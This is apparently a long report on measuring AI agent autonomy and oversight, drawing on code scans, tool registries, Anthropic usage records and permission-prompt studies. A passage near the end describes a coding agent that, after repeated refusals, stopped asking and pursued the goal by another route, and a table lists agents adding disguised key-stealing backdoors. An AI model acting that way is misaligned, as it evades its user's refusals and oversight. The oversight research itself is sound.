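Raters look for particular settings in the code. For orchestration, the setting is a maximum number of rounds or automatic replies. A maximum of one gives the lower score, no maximum gives the higher score, and any maximum above one gives the middle score, so an agent limited to two rounds scores the same as one limited to two thousand.

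The human-in-the-loop score depends on human_input_mode, the AutoGen framework's setting for when an agent asks for human input. "Always" gives the lower score, "terminate" (asking only about when to stop) gives the middle score, and "never" gives the higher score. If an application contains agents with different settings, it gets the middle score.

The setting can be misleading on its own. Even on "always", an agent may continue after a delay if the user doesn't respond and the developer has given it an automatic reply, much as at level 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user and several others that the user doesn't see.

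### The pilot

Three researchers used the method to score ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on a score for each attribute. They scored seven as never consulting the user, two as always doing so and one as in between. Eight could run any code, and seven of those could do so without being sealed off from the computer they ran on.

The figure of seven may be one too high. Cihon and colleagues write that two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one agent that requires a human in the loop and others that run without one. Under the scoring rule, both should get the middle score, but the published scores put Dream Team at "never" and GraphRAG at "always".

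The sample was also small and unrepresentative. It consisted of five of the most popular projects built on AutoGen and five that the researchers considered significant. Some, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build their own agents. A "never" for AutoGen Studio describes the code as released, but users can build agents with it that constantly ask for permission.

Defaults still matter because many people keep them. Cihon and colleagues found that developers using AutoGen mostly kept its default oversight settings, though Composio consistently overrode the default that isolates the code an agent runs. A framework's developers could therefore alter how much autonomy many applications grant by changing one default, and code inspection is an easy way to check whether the applications keep the new default.

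### How far the raters agreed

Raters who scored applications at random would sometimes agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It takes the share of pairs of ratings that match, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how common each score is. If raters give "higher" 80 per cent of the time and "middle" 20 per cent of the time, two scores picked at random will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Observed agreement of 80 per cent then gives a kappa of 0.38. If all three scores were equally common, chance agreement would be 33 per cent, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

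In the pilot, kappa was 0.64 overall, but it varied by attribute:

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The kappa for actions could be low even if the raters usually agreed, because eight of the ten applications ended up with the same score, which made chance agreement high. If the individual ratings were spread in the same way as the consensus scores, the raters agreed about 78 per cent of the time on actions and about 80 per cent of the time on orchestration. But a kappa of 0.30 does mean that they were poor at identifying the few applications that differed from the rest, and a useful score has to distinguish those applications.

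Cihon and colleagues explain why some attributes were hard to rate. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with another framework, so the actions available to an agent may not appear where a rater expects them. For observability, raters had to decide whether a debugging log really makes an ordinary user aware of what the agent is doing. Clearer rules could probably fix some of these problems.

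The human-in-the-loop score doesn't reflect what the person is asked to approve. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They leave open which is more autonomous, because the answer may depend on the actions that require approval.

### Scanning thousands of projects

Cihon and colleagues hoped that AI-assisted grading would extend their method to every open-source AutoGen application. No published study appears to have done this with all five attributes. AutoGen was also only one of more than a hundred agent frameworks by October 2025, according to *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025). Several 2026 studies instead scanned many projects for one or two features related to autonomy.

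In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for loops that let an agent keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their scanner translates code from eight frameworks into a common form, maps which steps can trigger which others, finds the cycles and checks whether a limit covers each one. A language model then filters out likely false alarms. The scanner reported 74 loops in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, spread across 47 projects. It took about 31 seconds per project on the 264 projects that had candidate loops.

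This work shows that looking for a setting is not enough to score orchestration. A missing limit doesn't always mean an endless loop. One of the scanner's false alarms involved an agent whose framework stops it after three rounds by default. And a limit on one agent may not stop a larger loop that keeps restarting it. An endless loop is also an odd kind of autonomy. In one confirmed case, an assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA could ask its model for a usable answer over and over, so it might run for hours without a person and accomplish nothing.

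Hou and colleagues also tested whether a general coding agent could do the scanner's job. Given three minutes per project, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 loops and processed over thirty times as much text as the scanner. In three runs, the scanner's ordinary code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but its AI filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real cases. Researchers who use AI to grade code should therefore report results from repeated runs.

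Other researchers have examined the settings files that developers store with their code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using these files to compare projects that grant agents high autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public projects that contained coding-agent setups. In 165 of them (6.2 per cent), the files pre-approved broad kinds of command, such as running any Python program.

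Kapner and colleagues distinguish between a permission's presence in a file, its documented meaning in a given product, and its use in a real deployment. They measured only the first two, and initially made an error on the second. Their scanner treated blanket permission for "find", a command that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because "find" can also launch other programs. Claude Code does not automatically approve that use, even when "find" has blanket permission. A second program that checked the scanner's work made the same mistake, so the perfect agreement between the two did not reveal it. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

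An update can also change what a setting does. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project-level setting that used to bypass its permission prompts, so the same file could give the agent far more autonomy in an older version. A developer who switches on auto-approve when starting the agent may leave no trace in the project's files, so 6.2 per cent is not an estimate of how many people use auto-approve.

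*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents that start work on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone typing a request. It confirmed such agents in 217 of 36,487 open-source projects, or 0.6 per cent. Most of these agents responded to events, usually by reviewing a proposed code change. They need little human involvement to start, but a person may still decide what to do with the review.

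They also checked records of whether the agents had run, and found that someone who read only the code could assume an agent was at work when it wasn't, or miss one that was. One project had logged 6,290 runs of a process that was supposed to use an agent to sort reported problems, but in the runs they checked, the process never got as far as starting the agent. Some developers had an account setting that automatically requests reviews from GitHub's Copilot agent, and this setting leaves nothing in the project's files.

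### Products whose code is closed

Outsiders can't inspect the code of most major agent products. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index were fully closed. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each product but did not test how the agents behaved.

The index shows broad differences between kinds of product on Feng's scale of user roles. Chat assistants mostly operate at L1 to L3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operate at L4 or L5 and give users few chances to step in. Business platforms are at L1 or L2 while someone is designing an agent, but often at L3 to L5 once the agent is running.

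The documentation also shows when some products ask for approval. Coding agents that run in a command window ask before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four others, even though these agents can run unattended. The four may have an undocumented stop option, but a customer should check before deploying them.

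Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries. Like SIPRI's researchers, they distinguished between finding no information about a feature and confirming that it was absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 products. The people who know the products best have therefore not checked most of the index in detail.

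The AI Agent Index (2025) website reports that autonomy levels are rising. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions cannot show this, because Staufer and colleagues substantially changed the inclusion rules and the information they collected. Showing a trend would require following the same products over time or choosing new samples by the same rules.

### Sorting 177,436 tools

Agent tools are easier to study than closed products because developers publish many of them. Most large AI companies support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server, which other people can install. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

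Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, sorted the tools by what they let an agent do:

| Type | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds or reads information | Searching the web |
| Reasoning | Analyses information or plans | Working through a biomedical question |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Editing a file or sending cryptocurrency |

Validators with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classified samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. This was higher than the pilot's 0.30 for actions, but the task was also easier, because the validators judged one tool at a time from its description, whereas Cihon's raters had to work out what a whole application could do.

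To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. O*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100, based on a survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein counted scores of 50 to 75 as medium stakes and anything above that as high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance had an unusually large number of tools in high-stakes occupations.

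These ratings are rough because they describe the occupation rather than the action. A tool that processes medical images can get the stakes rating of a medical job even though it can't prescribe anything. A tool that deletes files gets the same rating whether it deletes a spare copy or a hospital's only records. The matching adds further error because the specific task determines the occupation, and therefore the stakes, but Stein considers the matching less reliable for specific tasks than for broad fields of work.

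### What a download measures

Stein estimated how much people used the tools from download data, which came from two public software registries and covered 3,854 of the servers. By this measure, action tools rose from 27 per cent of usage in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, mainly because general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer were popular. Action tools made up only 36 per cent of all published tools, so developers were downloading them disproportionately often.

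Download counts measure installations rather than tool calls, so a server that someone tries once and forgets can count the same as one they use ten thousand times. The counts also miss copies that companies store internally and servers that run remotely. Automated systems that reinstall the same server on every new machine can inflate them. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what they rely on in routine work.

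Because the registries count servers and not tools, Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a developer installs a server with one tool for reading web pages and three for clicking, typing and submitting forms, and the agent reads 500 pages without using the other three. Stein would count 75 per cent of the tool use as action, although none of the agent's tool calls were actions.

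On one of the two registries, 13 servers account for 79 per cent of downloads, so misclassifying a few of their tools could noticeably change the overall share. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers and in February 2026 for the newer ones. A server that offered only perception tools in early 2025 and added action tools that summer would count as having had them all along. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent therefore reflects people moving to different servers and excludes any changes within a server.

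The starting figure is also less reliable than the final one. MCP was released in November 2024 and had about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. The early adopters may have been quite different from the developers who came later. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, so the direction is probably right, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

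### Action space and early warning

Even perfect records of tool use would not show how much autonomy agents exercise, because autonomy, according to Stein, depends on "how the system is configured", while an agent's tools determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. Two developers might connect the same browser tool to Claude Code, one approving every click and the other switching on auto-approve, and their downloads would look identical.

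The study's analysis of payment tools shows how easily a tool's capabilities can be confused with an agent's autonomy. It gives each server an "autonomy" score from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the server's tools can make payments directly. One server that scored 4 can send cryptocurrency without outside approval. But an agent using it may still have to ask its user first, and the server's description can't show whether it has to.

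An agent's action space can show what it is unable to do. An agent whose only tools read a calendar can't empty a bank account, even if no one supervises it. This reasoning fails once an agent can control a browser or run arbitrary code, because one general-purpose tool can do the work of thousands of specific ones. Such tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads over the period. Stein also expects the method to stop working if agents start writing their own tools as needed.

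For now, the main advantages of counting public tools are coverage and speed. Anthropic and OpenAI can each study only the agents that use their own services, while public tools come from many companies and independent developers, and anyone can count them. Public tools can also appear before AI companies release their own versions. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar was on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chat assistant and eight months before OpenAI did.

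The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of monitoring with the Bank of England. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That increase would give a regulator reason to start asking banks and AI companies for their records, though it doesn't show how much money agents were moving or who approved the payments.

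## What do usage records show about how agents are supervised?

An agent's code, settings and tools show what it could do and was permitted to do. The company that runs the agent can also record how it is used, including which tools it called, whether the user had switched off approvals and when the user stepped in. Anthropic's February 2026 study used millions of these records, covering whole sessions in Claude Code and individual tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude.

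### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code. The median length stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest turns became much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, and elsewhere the study gives it as about 42 minutes.

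The rise was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. But better models could still have been the main cause. Users may take weeks to discover what they can leave a new model to do, which would spread its effect over time.

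Anthropic has two guesses about the later decline. People returning from their holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks, and the user base was growing quickly, which could lower the figure by itself. For example, suppose Claude Code handles 10,000 turns a day and ten last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add another 10,000 turns, all short, only one turn in 2,000 lasts longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile falls even though existing users haven't changed anything.

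### Why turn length is a weak proxy

Turns can get shorter while agents do more by themselves. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and some agents now start subagents, which work on parts of a job at the same time. For example, an agent might spend 40 minutes alone on a repair. If an update lets it divide the repair among four subagents that each work for 15 minutes, the turn lasts only 15 minutes, but the agents have done 60 minutes of work without the developer. An agent that asks more questions will also have shorter turns, whether or not the questions are useful.

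A turn can also be long because the agent is waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined Claude Code activity data from companies that use Jellyfish's products for measuring software teams. Its small sample of very long runs included two in which the agent was making few decisions. One had lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. In the other, the agent was running a check every ten minutes and producing no output.

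Jellyfish's median turn lasted one minute, close to Anthropic's, but its 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's. This doesn't mean that the longest turns had doubled, because Jellyfish studied different users, included later months, and defines a turn differently. Its turns run until just before the user's next input, so they can include time when the agent was inactive. If an agent finishes in five minutes and the developer replies an hour later, Jellyfish might record a turn of about an hour, while Anthropic would record five minutes.

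Jellyfish also reports that a new model, Opus 4.7, increased how long agents can run. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, but settled near 90 by late April. The previous model's figure had stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. The increase looks more like a burst of experimentation than a lasting change.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

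Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had full auto-approve on in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

Experienced users both trust the agent more and interrupt it more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise. A new user sees each command before it runs and can refuse it, so they have little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when, for example, it starts editing the wrong file. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and that what matters is being in a position to intervene.

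This is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people who always wanted it to work more independently and eventually changed the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how people supervise them.

The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with the agent had presumably stopped long before then. The difference between new and experienced users could therefore come partly from who stayed rather than from changed habits.

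Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate, because they give the user more time to interrupt. If a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two, interrupting 5 and 9 per cent of turns amounts to 5 and 4.5 interruptions per hundred minutes. The experienced user would then interrupt slightly less often per minute of the agent's work.

Anthropic's explanation also requires that the people who use auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. The two averages can't establish this. Suppose experienced users have auto-approve on for 40 per cent of their turns:

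| | Interruptions with auto-approve on | Interruptions with it off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users switch to monitoring | 15% of turns | 5% of turns | 9% of turns |
| Users on auto-approve mostly leave the agent alone | 3% of turns | 13% of turns | 9% of turns |

Both patterns fit the published averages. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approve would show which is closer to the truth.

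Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own employees fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. The employees may have been supervising less, or the agent may have been making fewer mistakes that needed correcting. They also make the product, so their habits may not be typical.

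Counts of approvals and interruptions miss people who watch without intervening, so a developer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong looks the same as one who has left the room. Jellyfish tried to measure supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which the user is actively involved, and classed 30 per cent or less as low. Supervision was low in 9 per cent of turns below the 90th percentile in length, compared with 83 per cent of the very longest.

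Much of that difference follows from the definition. If a developer spends one minute typing an instruction and the agent then works for one minute, the developer was active for half the time. If the agent works for 94 minutes, the same instruction takes up about 1 per cent of the time. A developer who reads along for all 94 minutes without typing would probably still count as providing low supervision, because the measure depends on input. Jellyfish's data also can't distinguish an interruption from a message that gives the agent more information, so it can't be used to check Anthropic's finding.

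Jellyfish describes long runs as more productive, which might encourage companies to supervise agents less. The longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted one minute, so the long turns probably produced fewer commits per minute.

### When the agent stops to ask

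Claude Code asks its users for clarification more often than they interrupt it, according to Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 sessions. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Interruptions also increase with complexity, but more slowly.

Anthropic had Claude sort samples of these stops by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
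|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
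| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic describes the agent's questions as a way for it to limit its own autonomy. This fits a request for approval, since the agent could have gone ahead without asking, but it doesn't really fit a request for a missing password, which the agent needs to continue. Some questions may also come from the product's design. For example, Anthropic thinks Claude Code's Plan Mode may affect how often the agent stops.

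It is also unclear whether the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary. The agent could also ask twice as many questions on hard tasks and still miss the one that mattered. Researchers could look for such misses by checking whether, in sessions that went wrong, the agent had asked about the decision that caused the problem.

Users' reasons for interrupting are relevant to Anthropic's claim that experienced users actively monitor the agent. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only about a third of interruptions. In another 14 per cent, they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users are mostly quicker to stop a slow agent or take over an easy step, they would interrupt more often without catching more mistakes. A breakdown of the reasons by experience would help show whether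 this is the case.

### Scoring 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic can't measure how long turns last on its public API, so it used Claude to rate 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Claude could read the instructions and conversation that led up to each call. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm.

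Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Some of the groups were:

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking at intervals that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Adding a disguised backdoor that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
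| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Most of the actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely, and few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. The results may overstate some dangers, since Anthropic believes that many of the apparent thefts of data were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. The results may understate other dangers, because Anthropic left out groups with too few tool calls or customers, so a dangerous use by a single company would not appear.

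Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement rather than rigid criteria for each score, which allowed the ratings to reflect considerations that nobody had anticipated. As a result, a score of 7 has no fixed meaning, and Anthropic says the scores are more meaningful for comparing actions than in absolute terms. A regulator could reasonably use them to decide which kinds of agent to examine first, but not to set a rule such as "no agent above 7 without a licence".

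The comparisons can also be hard to interpret because Anthropic's description of high autonomy combines how much the agent decides for itself with how little people are involved. Sending meeting reminders requires very little decision-making, so its score of 7.6 presumably reflects the absence of a person. Two agents might both score 5 even if one follows a detailed script overnight with nobody there and the other devises its own plan but needs approval for every step. Separate scores for decision-making and human involvement would distinguish them.

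Scores are also hard to compare over time if the rater changes. Suppose Anthropic repeats the study next year with a newer model as the rater, and the average autonomy score rises from 5 to 6. Agents may have become more independent, or the new model may give higher scores for the same behaviour. Without fixed criteria that people could use to check some of the ratings, Anthropic would need to have the new model rate some of the old tool calls as well, to see how much of the change came from the rater.

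### How many tool calls involved a person?

Claude also classified the oversight of each tool call and identified at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, for 80 per cent of the calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

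The 73 per cent figure is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words even if that person isn't directing the agent, as when an agent checks users' comments for abuse. If Claude were wrong in one in ten of the cases where it found involvement, the true figure would be about 66 per cent, and if it were wrong in one in four, about 55 per cent.

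Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound on human involvement. In a footnote, it says that at most 80 per cent of tool calls had direct human oversight. But that figure includes calls whose only safeguard was restricted permissions, which don't require a person to do anything, so the 73 per cent figure is a more relevant limit.

Either figure could understate human oversight, because some of it happens where Anthropic can't see it. For example, a business's agent might draft a refund through the API and queue it for an employee to approve in the business's own software. Anthropic acknowledges that such reviews may exist. The manual checks could catch records that Claude had misread, but not reviews that the records don't include.

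Claude detected human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users who give the agent more independence.

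Classification errors might also explain part of the gap. Checking a comment for abuse is a simple task in which Claude can mistake a person's words for human involvement. If such mistakes were more common in simple tasks, they would inflate the 87 per cent more than the 67 per cent. The direction of the difference still seems believable because it matches what Anthropic found in Claude Code, but the size is uncertain.

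Although 0.8 per cent is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample. It is also a share of tool calls, not of jobs, so it can understate how many jobs involve an irreversible action. If an agent edits files 99 times and then sends one email to a customer on every job, only 1 per cent of its tool calls are irreversible, even though every job includes one.

### Who makes the decisions in a session?

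A later study of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who makes the decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to build and what would count as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

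This seems to measure exercised autonomy more closely than running time does, because it distinguishes an agent that carries out an engineer's plan from one that devises its own.

The percentages depend on how finely the model divides the decisions. If a developer makes three planning decisions and the agent makes one, its choice of approach, the developer's share is 75 per cent. If the model instead splits the agent's choice into three smaller decisions, the developer's share falls to 50 per cent. The percentages also give every decision the same weight, so choosing to delete a database counts the same as choosing a file name.

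Anthropic also found that the agent took about ten actions on average after each instruction, and sometimes more than a hundred. When users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, the agent still took about eight actions per turn, so even these users were not directing it one action at a time. It took about 16 per turn when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

More actions per instruction don't always mean less human direction. Claude rated how much each user appeared to know about the task, and each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. The pattern held when Anthropic compared users with similar occupations doing similar work. One example of an expert is an accountant who can't program but tells Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce. Such an instruction might keep the agent working longer because it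 contains more of the user's decisions.

The attributions are hard to check. Claude Code automatically records changes to code, and these records confirmed the model's label for more than 90 per cent of the sessions it had classified as creating or modifying code. There is no such record of who made a decision. Anthropic also compared its classifications with those of a strong reference model, and the two matched on most sessions. But two models can make the same mistake, and Anthropic notes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

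The June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that the company still needs a way to measure it. The turn lengths, auto-approve rates and interruption rates in the February study also come from interactive sessions. These measures therefore leave out agents that start on a schedule or run as part of another program, which probably have the least supervision.

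### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic's records cover only agents that use its own models, and nearly half of the tool calls on its API are for software engineering. Developers can often check an agent's work by running the program before they release it. In law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic therefore expects that people in other fields may take longer to stop approving individual steps, or may supervise agents differently.

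Surveys can cover more than one provider. In 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who had deployed agents. According to Anthropic and Stein's summary, these agents tended to be simple, work on tasks with few steps and have people supervising them. Surveys can reveal oversight that API records miss, such as an employee reviewing an agent's reports before clients see them. But respondents may describe how they intended people to supervise an agent rather than how people actually do it.

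The mix of tasks seems to differ on other services. Also in 2025, Yang and colleagues found that people used Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that can do things such as book flights, mostly for productivity and learning. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, programming made up 58 per cent of usage, according to research that Stein cites. These figures don't measure how people supervise agents, but they suggest that a supervision rate from one company's records may not apply to agents in general, because the work varies so much between services.

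AI companies have also begun to publish figures about their own staff. The news site Decrypt reported (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

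The DeepMind figures show why the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of autonomy. An agent can write every line of a change while a person tells it what to do. The 88 per cent figure is more informative, but "steer or contribute" could cover anything from making a single correction to rewriting half the code. It also isn't comparable with the 73 per cent from Anthropic's API, since a code change may involve dozens of tool calls, and a person who helps with one of them counts as having contributed to the whole change.

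Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to a September report (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An agent could lead a project while people approve every important step, so the figure could be true even if a person contributed to all of the work.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This figure measures capability if OpenAI set the tasks as a test, but it would come much closer to measuring how much autonomy the agents exercise if the tasks were a sample of its researchers' everyday work.

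## Does a human approval mean that a human decided?

Most measures treat an approval as a sign of less autonomy. The ten-level scale ranks an agent that waits for approval below one that doesn't, and an approved tool call counts towards the 73 per cent of calls in Anthropic's API records that appeared to involve a person. This makes sense if the person understood the request, could have refused it and had time to judge it. If not, the agent may in effect have made the decision, and the measure will understate the autonomy it exercised.

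An approval gives a person real control only if they would have refused a bad request. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can intervene only if they can recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. Without both, oversight may create an "illusion of control", in which someone is responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether overseers can realistically do it at each decision.

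### How developers answer permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their coding agents and then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about requests. They could choose more than one answer:

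| How respondents handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check which file the request names | 32% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 per cent said they take extra care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent with unexpected requests. Permission to delete a folder is therefore probably better evidence of a human decision than permission to read a file.

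Respondents may also overrate their understanding. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

Refusing may not stop an agent either. After the same interviewee refused OpenAI's Codex several times, it stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission systems should let people distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. A log that records only "denied" doesn't show which the person meant, or whether the agent later achieved the same result by other means.

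These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits. In a separate question, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with the 48 per cent who said they read requests carefully.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Salerno and colleagues compare it to habituation to security warnings, which people notice less after seeing them repeatedly. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

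Most of the requests people approve may be safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

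The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Some of the decline could also come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that approvals in ordinary use probably include many that nobody really considered.

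Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, although users can choose another setting. Later records will therefore contain fewer human approvals, and researchers will need to avoid counting automated checks as human approvals.

Asking for approval more often can even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending only some. Suppose a developer catches half of the dangerous commands when asked about 20 commands a day, but only a tenth when asked about all 200. If the 20 include four-fifths of the dangerous commands, the developer stops 40 per cent of them rather than 10 per cent. A measure that counted approvals would still rate the developer who reviews all 200 as providing far closer supervision. The paper's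 evidence comes from modelling, so it doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

### What a single request leaves out

Earlier research on phone permissions examined requests for access to protected resources. Salerno and colleagues identify a difference with coding agents, which choose their commands as the task unfolds, so the developer has to judge what each command would do and whether it fits the job they delegated.

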